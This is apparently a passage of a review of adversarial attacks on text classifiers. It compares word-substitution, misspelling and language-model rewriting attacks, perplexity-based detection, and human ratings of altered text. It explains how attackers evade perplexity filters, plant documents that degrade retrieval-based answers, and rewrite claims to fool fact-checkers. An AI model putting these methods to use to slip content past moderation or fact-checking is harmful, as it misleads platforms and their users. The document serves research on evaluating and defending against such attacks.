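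Average meaning ratings rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR. People's accuracy at spotting altered MR reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. But the attack now rarely succeeded. The table shows its success rate against BERT with all the constraints and with each one removed. SNLI and MultiNLI are natural language inference tasks.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without grammar check | Without sentence-encoder threshold | Without word-vector threshold |
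|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

The word-vector threshold does most of the filtering. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, even though every change had to pass a sentence-encoder threshold of 0.98. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that sentence encoders' similarity scores drop only slightly when a word is replaced with a bad substitute.

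Hauser and colleagues found the same with other attacks. PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, has no similarity threshold, and it succeeded on 65.0% of AG's News items against BERT. When they added a word-vector threshold of only 0.5, its success rate fell to 16.4%.

Morris and colleagues also tried the two sets of altered texts as training data. If attacks expose real weaknesses, training on altered texts with their correct labels should make a model harder to fool. Jin and colleagues had reported that such training raised BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues attacked the 9,595 MR training reviews and got 7,382 altered texts from TextFooler but only 825 from TFAdjusted. They added each set to the original training data and trained five models on each combined set.

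Neither set made the models significantly more robust. Results varied a lot between training runs, and Morris and colleagues suspect that the earlier improvement came from a single lucky run. Training on TextFooler's texts slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. One plausible reason is that some of TextFooler's texts were mislabeled, such as the "sappy motorbike" review, which was labeled positive. But TextFooler also supplied nine times as many texts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their quality from the effect of their number.

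### Are the substitutes synonyms?

Chiang and Lee examined where the bad substitutes come from. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS combines the groups for all of a word's senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". PWWS would also consider "urge" and "advocate", which belong to another sense. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in AG's News, only about 20% got a synonym in the right sense. About 75% got one in the wrong sense, and nearly 4% got another form of the same word or a related one, such as a verb in a different tense.

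Nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors did worse. The table shows the average makeup of the 30 nearest words for each word that TextFooler changed in AG's News.

| Type of candidate | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym in a wrong sense | 1.01 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

These numbers partly reflect how few synonyms a word has. An attack that tries 30 substitutes for "recommend" can't get 30 synonyms when WordNet lists only one. WordNet also leaves out some words that would fit well enough. Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate the 27 words in the last row, although most of the examples they print are unrelated to the original word. Still, an attack with so few good candidates depends almost entirely on its constraints to reject the bad ones.

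Word-vector similarity only partly identifies substitutes that preserve meaning. Chiang and Lee measured how well it separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, which counter-fitting is designed to separate from synonyms, and at least 0.90 against random words. It scored only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word, it scored 0.43, which is worse than chance, because a form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than any true synonym is. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours changes of word form, which tend to be ungrammatical.

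TFAdjusted's grammar checker, LanguageTool, was supposed to catch grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee tested it on 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors, changing verbs to forms that were certainly wrong. They made an average of 4.37 such changes per item, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per item. So although LanguageTool found no new errors in TFAdjusted's output, it would have missed many if they were there. Morris and colleagues' own example of a successful TFAdjusted attack changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". This preserves most of the meaning, but few people would call "films" a synonym of "film".

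### Robust models or a weak search?

The fall in success from around 90% to around 10% could mean that models mostly cope with changes that really preserve meaning, as Hauser and colleagues argue. They showed people single substitutions by four attacks on BERT, each with a few words of context, and had them rate from 1 to 7 whether the meaning was the same. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BAE scored lowest even though it had the highest sentence-encoder threshold of the four, 0.936.

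An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of fully valid attacks from

P(valid attack) = Σ p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of substitutions that people accept. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 5.8% of the time and one that changes three 1.4%. They estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid and about 1% of BAE's.

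This calculation treats substitutions in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this overestimates the share of valid attacks, since readers are less likely to accept a text with many changes. It could also underestimate that share, because good substitutes may cluster in certain texts. In the extreme case, if 24% of the texts had only good substitutes and the others only bad ones, 24% of the attacks would be valid. The estimate also counts a long review as a failure if a single substitute is poor. The figure of 96% to 99% invalid attacks is therefore uncertain, but the low ratings of single substitutions don't depend on this calculation.

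Alternatively, valid adversarial texts may exist that TextFooler's search fails to find. The search ranks the words once and never reconsiders a choice. Morris and colleagues tested this possibility on MR by running the genetic attack's search under TextFooler's constraints and then under TFAdjusted's. That search keeps a population of altered texts, combines parts of the best ones and makes further changes over several generations.

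| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

(TextFooler's success rate on MR is 86.6% in the earlier comparison and 91.1% here, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Under the strict constraints, the genetic search used over 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's search and raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than the genetic attack's, but its search was weaker under equal constraints, so its advantage came from looser constraints.

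Results from Yoo and colleagues also support the idea that the search is weak. They tested several searches on BERT with counter-fitted neighbours and similarity thresholds of 0.9. On MR, ranking words by deletion succeeded on 17.0% of reviews and the best searches on 21.8%. On the longer Yelp reviews, ranking succeeded on 33.7% and the best search on 47.2%, but the best search needed about 20,000 queries per review instead of 189. The gap on MR was much larger with substitutes from the HowNet database, at 53.6% and 82.4%. However, they applied no word-vector threshold to those substitutes because they assumed that words from a curated database would be similar enough, which Chiang and Lee's results for WordNet make doubtful.

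A better search would therefore find more valid attacks, especially on long texts, but it would not reverse most of the fall in success rate. In Yoo and colleagues' Yelp test, the best search found 40% more attacks than the ranking did. The same improvement would raise TFAdjusted's success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to about 7.4%, still far below 93.2%.

That doesn't make BERT robust to every change that preserves meaning. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also reject substitutes that their raters accepted, so the strict success rates leave out some valid attacks. The rates also include ungrammatical attacks that LanguageTool missed. All of these attacks replace one word at a time. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would perform on careful paraphrases of whole sentences, and Tao and colleagues' tests of newer models don't cover paraphrase either.

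Some of BERT's remaining weakness may come from unfamiliar wording. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of its training texts in which random neighbours replaced important words. This training didn't involve running any attack, but it cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90.5% to 29.8% and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered reviews.

None of this shows that models resist misspellings. TFAdjusted uses LanguageTool, which checks spelling as well as grammar, so its constraints would reject most of DeepWordBug's edits before they reached the classifier, including those that any reader could correct.

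## Fluency and constraints from language models

A fluency check measures how well an altered text reads as ordinary language, without comparing it to the original as a similarity check does. Researchers usually run this check with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token. Typos and badly chosen synonyms make a text harder to predict, so attackers can use a language model to avoid suspicious changes, and defenders can use one to look for them.

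### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 4 means that each token in the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely ones. Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, so the perplexity is 0.004^(−1/4), or about 4.0.

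Now suppose a typo splits the third word into three fragments with probabilities 0.001, 0.05 and 0.02. The product falls to 0.00000004, the number of tokens rises to six, and the perplexity is about 17. (This keeps the last token at 0.4. In practice, a typo often makes the following words harder to predict too.)

Splitting can also hide a typo. If the first fragment has a probability of 0.001 but makes the next two easy to guess, at 0.9 each, the perplexity is only 5.6. The misspelt word as a whole has a probability of 0.00081, far below the original 0.1, but the two easy fragments raise the average probability per token.

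A different tokenizer might keep the same misspelling in one piece. If that piece also had a probability of 0.00081, the perplexity would be about 13 instead of 5.6, even though the text and its total probability are the same. Perplexities from models with different tokenizers are therefore not comparable. Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens removes this particular problem and gives 13 in both cases.

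A typo has little effect on the perplexity of a long text. If a text has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and a typo replaces one token with three fragments whose joint probability is one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 21. Some detectors therefore measure perplexity in short windows. A five-token window that includes all three fragments would have a perplexity of about 53.

### Fluent, grammatical and natural

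A text can have low perplexity and still read badly, because perplexity only measures how predictable the text is. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) built texts that are unrelated to a given sentence but that a model scores as very similar to it. To evade a perplexity filter, they filled part of each text with very common words, because language models assign high probability to a common word that keeps repeating. One result ends in "and of of of of of". This lowered the perplexity but made the text even less fluent.

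A grammatical sentence can also be hard to predict, such as "The dentist waxed the submarine". Correct spelling doesn't guarantee low perplexity either. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives an example in which a classifier labels a favourable film review negative when the words "zoning tapping fiennes" are added to the start. A spelling checker would find little wrong with these words, but they make no sense together.

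Naturalness differs from fluency because it depends on where the text is supposed to come from. The refinancing email with "nwes" and "thuosands" has a higher perplexity than a clean copy would, but careless senders do write such emails. A text can also be too fluent for its source. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite political statements. The successful rewrites were more fluent by perplexity, averaging between 73 and 111 depending on the system under attack, compared with 207 for the originals. But they sounded less like politicians and were harder to read, at about college level instead of eighth grade.

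### Perplexity as a detector

A defender can block every text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on five datasets. They set the threshold to catch 90% of their attack texts and counted how many genuine texts it would also block.

| Type of attack text | Genuine texts blocked |
|---|---|
| No attempt at fluency | 0–5% |
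| Padded with common words | 16–77% |
| Written with a language model's help | 14–95% |

The filter works well against attackers who don't try to evade it, but stopping those who do would require blocking so many genuine texts that few services could use it.

Attack texts do not always have higher perplexity than genuine ones, although this is usually assumed. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. They planted documents written by a language model that led these systems to give vague, useless answers. To test perplexity as a detector, they used the AUC, the chance that a random planted document has a higher perplexity than a random genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

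The AUC was 0.760 on HotpotQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, and 0.548 on general questions from Natural Questions. On financial questions from FiQA it was 0.197, so the genuine document had the higher perplexity in about 80% of pairs. A filter for unusually low perplexity would do fairly well on FiQA, with an AUC of 0.803, but would reach only 0.240 on HotpotQA. A defender would have to know whether genuine documents tend to have higher or lower perplexity in each domain.

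Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, found much the same for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news rewritten by language models. With thresholds chosen to wrongly flag at most 1% of genuine texts, the filter missed 77–100% of the rewrites, and a version with windows of five tokens missed 98–100%. In one test on spam, the windowed version caught 93% of texts from a cruder attack, which pastes instructions to the classifier into the message. It caught none of that attack's hate speech, toxic comments or fake news.

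These studies tested fluent rewrites and other attack texts, not misspellings. DeepWordBug at its full budget should be much easier to catch, since a news item with errors in three-quarters of its words would have a very high perplexity. Two misspellings in a 200-word email probably wouldn't stand out from ordinary typing mistakes.

### Rejecting improbable candidates

An attacker can run the same check before sending anything. The attack generates candidate changes as usual, puts each one into the text, and discards those the language model scores as too improbable. TextAttack lists such a constraint for the genetic attack and for another synonym attack from 2018, by Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues.

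Song and colleagues used a softer version that trades fluency against the attacker's goal. Their search looks for the text c that maximises

(1 − β) × (score on the attacker's goal) + β × log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of the text under a language model and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much fluency counts. A hard limit rejects every text beyond it, but this sum can accept an improbable text if it does enough for the attacker.

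A hard limit on how much an attack may lower a text's probability under a language model would leave a misspelling attack with few options, since almost every typo lowers it. In synonym attacks, a language-model check removes words that don't fit the words around them, but it doesn't measure whether a word means the same as the one it replaced. The genetic attack had such a check, yet readers in Morris and colleagues' study doubted that its texts kept their meaning.

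The check is also slow, because the language model has to score every attempt. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore argued for using a language model to propose the substitutes instead.

### Letting a masked model choose the words

BERT is a masked language model, meaning that it learned its general knowledge of language by filling in hidden words. Unlike a model that predicts the next token, it uses the text on both sides of the gap, so its suggestions usually fit the whole sentence. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, all published in 2020, are attacks that use masked language models to suggest changes. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the advantage with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list that ignores context might replace "poor" with "broke", but a masked model is more likely to suggest something like "terrible".

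| | BERT-Attack | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that suggests words | BERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
| Possible changes | Replace a word | Replace or insert a word | Replace or insert a word, or merge two into one |
| Can the model see the word it replaces? | Yes | No | No |
| Main checks | Sentence-encoder similarity; list of antonyms for sentiment tasks | Sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.8; part of speech for replacements | Probability above 0.005; similarity above 0.7 |

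Like DeepWordBug, BAE and BERT-Attack rank the words by importance and then change them in that order. BAE masks a word or inserts a mask next to it, takes BERT's 50 most likely suggestions for the mask, and removes those that fail its checks. It chooses among the rest by the same rule as TextFooler.

CLARE, introduced in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), ranks possible changes instead of words. With a blank for the hidden position, its three operations on "the food was really good" could give:

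- Replace: the food was ___ good
- Insert: the food was really ___ good
- Merge: the food was ___

The model then fills the blank. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which presents a later attack that reuses these operations, gives CLARE's thresholds. A word needs a probability of only 0.005, which leaves many options in a short sentence about food.

BERT-Attack shows BERT the complete text, with no words hidden. Li and colleagues explain this with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" is hidden, "dog" fits just as well, so seeing the original word helps BERT stay closer to the meaning. Showing the complete text also lets BERT suggest replacements for every word in a single pass.

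BERT-Attack can replace a rare word with a non-word, because BERT splits rare words into pieces and makes suggestions for each piece separately. The attack combines these suggestions and keeps the combinations with the lowest perplexity. Three pieces with 20 suggestions each give 8,000 combinations. In an example printed in a later study, BERT-Attack changed the surname "frevert" to "frucg", which looks like a DeepWordBug typo even though BERT-Attack was meant to produce fluent text.

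BERT-Attack lowered accuracy slightly further than TextFooler with fewer changes. On Yelp reviews, it lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, whereas TextFooler lowered it to 6.6% by changing 12.8%. On AG's News, BERT-Attack still had to change 15.4% of the words, about seven in an average 43-word item.

Garg and Ramakrishnan asked three annotators to rate how natural the texts were, based on grammar and on how likely each text was to come from the original dataset. On two datasets, the originals scored 4.26 and 4.35 out of 5, BAE's replacements scored 3.91 and 3.89, and TextFooler's scored 3.17 and 3.41. In one of their examples, TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE wrote "This movie offers enough delights and surprises".

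### Fluent words with the opposite meaning

A masked language model is good at finding words that fit a context, but a word's opposite usually fits equally well. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may suggest "bad" for "good". The new sentence is fluent, and its perplexity may be no higher than the original's, but it is a negative review, so a classifier that labels it negative is correct.

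The search makes this mistake more likely. The importance ranking selects "good" for replacement, and of all the fluent options, "bad" probably lowers the probability of "positive" the most. Without some check on meaning, the attack would often reverse what the text says and count the result as a success.

The usual checks don't reliably prevent this. Sultana and colleagues compared "The project was a complete success, exceeding all expectations" with "The project was a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". Google's Universal Sentence Encoder gave the pair a cosine similarity of 0.82, which would pass both BAE's threshold of 0.8 and CLARE's of 0.7. BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their vectors in context, gave 0.96.

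BERT-Attack removes known antonyms from the suggestions, but only for sentiment tasks. An antonym list also can't catch a replacement that weakens a word without reversing its meaning. In one of BAE's examples, "Our server was great and we had perfect service" became "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service". "Decent" is much fainter praise than "great", but few dictionaries would list them as opposites.

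Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators recognised the correct sentiment in 90–96% of the original texts, 84–85% of the texts where BAE had replaced words, and 79–83% of TextFooler's texts. When Hauser and colleagues asked people the harder question of whether single substitutions kept the meaning, they accepted far fewer of BERT-Attack's and BAE's than of TextFooler's. Words that fit the context made the texts more natural, but they were further from the original meaning than TextFooler's clumsy near-synonyms.

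The version of BAE that both replaces and inserts words is further evidence against relying on the encoder, because adding one word can change a sentence a great deal while barely changing its vector. Its texts had higher average similarity scores than those with replacements only, since insertion leaves the original words in place, but annotators found them less natural and recognised their sentiment less often.

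### Rewriting with large language models

Recent attacks use a language model to rewrite much or all of the text instead of single words. These rewrites don't keep the small edit distance that DeepWordBug relies on. Bethany and colleagues' successful rewrites had average edit distances of 70 to 86 from statements that averaged 103 characters. Only meaning still connects the rewrite to the original, so the attack depends heavily on how well it checks that the two texts mean the same thing.

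| Study | What the attack optimises | Checks on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Sultana and colleagues (2025) | Fooling the classifier, over up to eight rounds of revision | A language model's similarity score |
| *Q-FAKER* (2025) | Fooling a substitute classifier | None after writing; it keeps the first half of the text |
| *RL-ATTACK* (2026) | Lowering the probability of the correct label | None in the reward setting used |
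| Bethany and colleagues (2026) | Fooling a fact-checking system, in up to 10 tries | Two similarity scores; two checks by language models |

#### Language models working together

Sultana and colleagues used language models for several steps of their attack, including working out why the classifier had caught a text, rewriting the text and scoring its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack counted as successful if the label changed and the similarity score was at least 6 or 7, depending on the model. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was used for every step and as the classifier, the full version of the attack succeeded on 47–52% of spam, 65% of fake news, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hate speech.

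The highest success rates may be the least meaningful. Sultana and colleagues found that the rewrites of hateful and toxic texts were often less aggressive. In one example, a tweet still rated a person out of ten but no longer insulted them. In another, an angry comment lost all its swearing and became a fairly polite complaint. The attack had removed the content that gave these texts their original labels, so a moderator might well allow both rewrites, and the classifier may have labelled them correctly.

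Fake news raises the same problem. The false claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became the claim that he "supported" it, which could be true. In spam, the rewrites often left out links and phone numbers or replaced them with placeholders. A spammer would need to put the real ones back, and the filter might then catch the message.

#### Rewriting without queries

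*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) never queries the target. It keeps the first half of the text and uses GPT-2 to write a new second half. It steers GPT-2 towards words that a substitute classifier, trained on a different dataset for the same task, gets wrong. Its texts fooled BERT classifiers in 43% and 55% of cases on two datasets of sensitive information, but in only 5% and 0.7% on two sets of spam.

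DeepWordBug succeeded on at most 8% of texts in any of the eight datasets, but Na and colleagues allowed it only 10 queries. It needs one query per word just to rank the words, and the spam emails average over 300 words, so it had little chance of working.

On a set of Amazon reviews, Q-FAKER's texts had an average perplexity of 26, compared with 194 for the synonym attack PWWS and 1,281 for BERT-Attack. They also had slightly fewer grammatical errors than the originals. But their similarity to the originals, measured with a sentence encoder, was 0.75, below PWWS's 0.85, and on three other datasets it was 0.53 to 0.57.

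The perplexities can be misleading. CT-GAT, a 2023 attack that learns from the output of other attacks, averaged a perplexity of 2.75 on one set of toxic comments. Ordinary English is rarely so predictable, and the paper's one example of CT-GAT's output contains "frev3rt", "whoalley" and "ofifce". The low figure is therefore not evidence of fluency, and may come from repetition, as with Song and colleagues' padding, or from a measurement error.

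A new second half can also lose information from the old one. Na and colleagues present one rewrite as an example of preserved meaning, but it changes two people's affiliation from "enrons office of the chairman" to "the same enrons group". The new sentence reads well but omits where they worked. In a task about detecting sensitive company information, that detail may be the reason for the label.

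#### A trained policy

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results. They train a small part of BERT to choose substitutes that work against a particular classifier. Their general reward is

reward = α × (drop in the probability of the correct label) + (1 − α) × (sentence-encoder similarity)

Chen and colleagues found no clear benefit from tuning the settings and chose α = 1, which gives similarity a weight of zero. The reward doesn't include fluency either, and they list the lack of a grammar constraint as a limitation.

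On natural language inference, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 2.0% on SNLI and to 0.8–0.9% on the two parts of MultiNLI. Without the extra training, it had already lowered accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%. Although the attack is built from a language model, it again produced a typo in one example, replacing the full stop after "people" with a "g" to give "peopleg". BERT then no longer predicted that one sentence followed from the other.

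Similarity rose with training even though the attack was not rewarded for it. On SNLI, it rose from 0.60 to 0.65, perhaps because the trained attack changed fewer tokens. It changed 5.1% of tokens, compared with 12.4% for BERT-Attack. But the attack alters only the second sentence, which averages 8 words in SNLI, and changing one word in 8 is a 12.5% change. The 5.1% therefore seems to be calculated over both sentences, including the unaltered first one. If the similarity score also covers both sentences, the comparison makes the new attack look better than it is.

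#### Rewriting claims for fact-checkers

Bethany and colleagues attack systems that look up evidence and decide whether a claim is true. One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim, and another improves its instructions after each failure. The attack uses only the system's final verdict. A rewrite must exceed a threshold on two similarity measures, keep the claim's main assertion as judged by GPT-4o, and be coherent as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

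The attack succeeded on 20–40% of claims against three modern systems and on 97% against an older one that matches keywords. DeepWordBug succeeded on only 0.2–2.0% against the modern systems, but the difference is hard to interpret. DeepWordBug needs probabilities, so it had to attack a substitute model, and its success depended on the results transferring to the real target. Its texts also had to pass the same coherence check, which covers grammar and readability, so its misspellings may have failed that check whether or not they would have fooled the target. Without the second agent's help, the rewriting agent still succeeded on 15–36% of claims, so most of the advantage comes from rewriting whole sentences and having direct access to the target.

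The successful rewrites often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues treat this as a change of style, but hedging can change whether a claim is true. If a newspaper reported a bribe that never happened, "The senator took a bribe" is false but "The senator reportedly took a bribe" is true. A fact-checker that changes its verdict after such a rewrite may therefore be correct.

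### When language models judge each other's text

In several of these studies, one language model writes the text and another, or the same one, checks whether it is good enough. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may be biased when it checks its own rewrites. A model that treats "supported" and "was responsible for" as equivalent when rewriting will probably do the same when checking.

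Perplexity is similarly biased toward machine-written text. Language models generate text by choosing probable tokens, and models trained on similar data tend to assign high probability to the same tokens. Low perplexity for machine-written text therefore mainly shows that the text resembles other machine-written text.

Even an independent and fairly accurate judge can leave many bad texts among the successes. Suppose a model rewrites 1,000 texts and changes the meaning of 100 (all numbers here are invented). The judge catches 80 of these, so 20 get through along with the 900 faithful rewrites. Only about 2% of the approved texts are bad. But the classifier may well give all 20 a new label, because their content has changed. If it also misclassifies 5% of the faithful rewrites, that adds 45 valid successes. The study would report 65 successes, of which 31% are invalid. Allowing the attack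 several tries makes this worse, because the judge can make a mistake on each new version.

Some judges are worse than others. In Sultana and colleagues' study, Llama 3 70B gave high similarity scores to rewrites that contained only fragments of the original message. GPT-4o did better, giving the opposite sentences about the project a 1, the lowest possible score. But that pair was easy, and GPT-4o also approved rewrites that removed the insults from hateful tweets.

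Bethany and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by adding similarity measures from other models. They set the thresholds using 200 pairs of texts rated by three people. The raters agreed perfectly on coherence but much less on whether the meaning was the same, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, the pairs didn't come from successful attacks, where errors matter most. Bethany and colleagues leave human evaluation of the actual attacks to future work.

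Na and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare Q-FAKER's texts with BERT-Attack's in 166 cases, without telling it which attack produced which. It rated Q-FAKER's more natural in 102 cases but better at keeping the meaning in only 84, about half. Four people then rated texts from two datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the rewrites slightly more natural than the originals, at 4.11 versus 3.93 on one dataset and 3.87 versus 3.64 on the other. Many of the originals were informal, ungrammatical posts, so the preference for smoother text isn't only a bias of language models. The four raters gave the rewrites 3.84 and 3.82 for meaning preservation.

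## What human readers notice

A reader of an altered text may notice a mistake, suspect tampering, or fail to understand the text. Any of these can happen without the others. In "We waited twenty minutes for a tabel", most people would see only a typing error. A review that says "The waiter was rdue, the soup was disgutsing and the whole evening was afwul" is just as easy to understand, but only the harsh words are misspelt, so a reader might suspect the writer of trying to get past a filter. Attacks that rank words by importance tend to produce this pattern. A single error can also confuse people. In "I left your keys in the bot", one missing letter makes it unclear whether the keys are in the boat or the boot.

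### The cost of jumbled letters

Gao and colleagues never tested DeepWordBug's output on readers. They cite an experiment in which people read text with jumbled letters about 11% more slowly than normal text, and infer that most readers can understand their altered texts too. They acknowledge that readability is subjective.

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) responded to a popular internet message claiming that the order of letters hardly matters to readers. They tracked readers' eye movements on sentences such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". According to *Reading without spaces*, a later study of letter order, people read these sentences fairly fluently, but their eyes rested longer on the words and went back more often.

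The cost depended heavily on which letters Rayner and colleagues had moved:

| Position of the jumbled letters | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None jumbled | 255 | – |
| Middle of the word | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | 163 | 36% |

The 11% therefore applies only to letters inside a word. A researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge adds that people often don't notice such misspellings.

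*Eye movements when reading transposed text* (White, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compared swaps at the edges of a word, such as "rpoblem" and "problme", with swaps inside it, such as "porblem" and "probelm". Swaps at the edges disrupted reading more, and swaps of the first letter disrupted it most. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* reports the same pattern in young and older adults. The older readers still answered comprehension questions accurately, so a swap can slow people down considerably without making them misunderstand.

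DeepWordBug can change a word's first and last letters. In the email about the east Texas gas system, 10 of the 14 misspelt words have a wrong first or last letter, as in "woulg", "hte" and "che". Most of its edits also aren't swaps. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* illustrates the difference between swapping and replacing letters with "mnokey", which still contains all the letters of "monkey", and "mrekey", which has lost two of them.

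Readers also rely on the rest of the sentence. *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals*, which reviews earlier experiments, reports that people identify jumbled words more easily in a meaningful sentence than on their own, and that jumbling the letters at the start of a word slows reading more when the word is rare. An attack that misspells 30 words of a 40-word news item leaves little context for identifying any of them. The 11% slowdown is therefore a poor estimate of how much DeepWordBug slows readers at its full budget, though it may be about right for a couple of inner-letter swaps in a long email. It also doesn't measure suspicion, since someone can read "afwul" quickly and still wonder why the writer misspelt it.

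### Word substitutions and 378 readers

In a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked participants about suspicion, but only for attacks that substitute words, so the results bear on misspellings only indirectly. They left out character-level attacks on the grounds that people detect them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. They didn't test these claims, and the first isn't always true, since participants in TextBugger's user study found only 30% of that attack's edits.

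The researchers ran nine attacks from the TextAttack library on sentiment classifiers for film and business reviews, and used texts of up to 50 words. They recruited 378 adults, of whom 136 were native or bilingual English speakers. The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Each participant saw five altered and five original texts in random order, one at a time. They judged the sentiment, the grammar and how clear the meaning was, and said whether a human had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
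2. They saw four more altered texts, each with the number of changed words, and had to pick out that many words.
3. They compared those four texts with the originals and judged whether the changes had added grammatical errors or altered the meaning.

Participants recognised the correct sentiment in 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. They suspected a computer in 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. With equal numbers of each, they correctly judged whether a text had been altered about 69% of the time, almost the same accuracy Morris and colleagues found for film reviews altered by TextFooler.

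| Attack | Correct sentiment | Suspected | Changed words found, number not given | Changed words found, number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% | 45.3% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 39.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 44.3% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 46.7% | 54.7% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 63.7% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 54.7% |
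| Kuleshov's attack | 86.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 52.4% |

(FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack, and IGA and PSO also search by evolving a population of texts. The third column of figures covers only texts that participants suspected.)

Across attacks, the texts that aroused more suspicion were not consistently harder to understand. BAE and CLARE, which use language models to choose fitting words, aroused less suspicion than most, but readers recognised the sentiment of their texts little better than chance. The attacks had probably changed the meaning of many of those texts while keeping them fluent. With Kuleshov's attack, readers judged the sentiment almost as accurately as in the originals but suspected nearly two-thirds of the texts.

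Readers were more suspicious of altered texts that confused them. They suspected 25.5% of the altered texts they found very clear and 86.8% of those whose meaning was unclear. Changing more words also made texts less clear and more likely to be suspected. The same probably holds for misspellings, and if so, DeepWordBug's unnecessary edits make its output more likely to arouse suspicion.

Grammatical errors probably made readers more suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that they did not, probably because they misread the answers to their questionnaire. They say that readers suspected 44.6% of texts with errors and 73.0% of texts without. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the two figures belong to the "yes" and "no" answers, as the paper's table suggests, readers were much more suspicious of ungrammatical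 texts. The same mistake would also explain why people seemed to report fewer errors as the number of changed words rose, while an automatic grammar checker found more.

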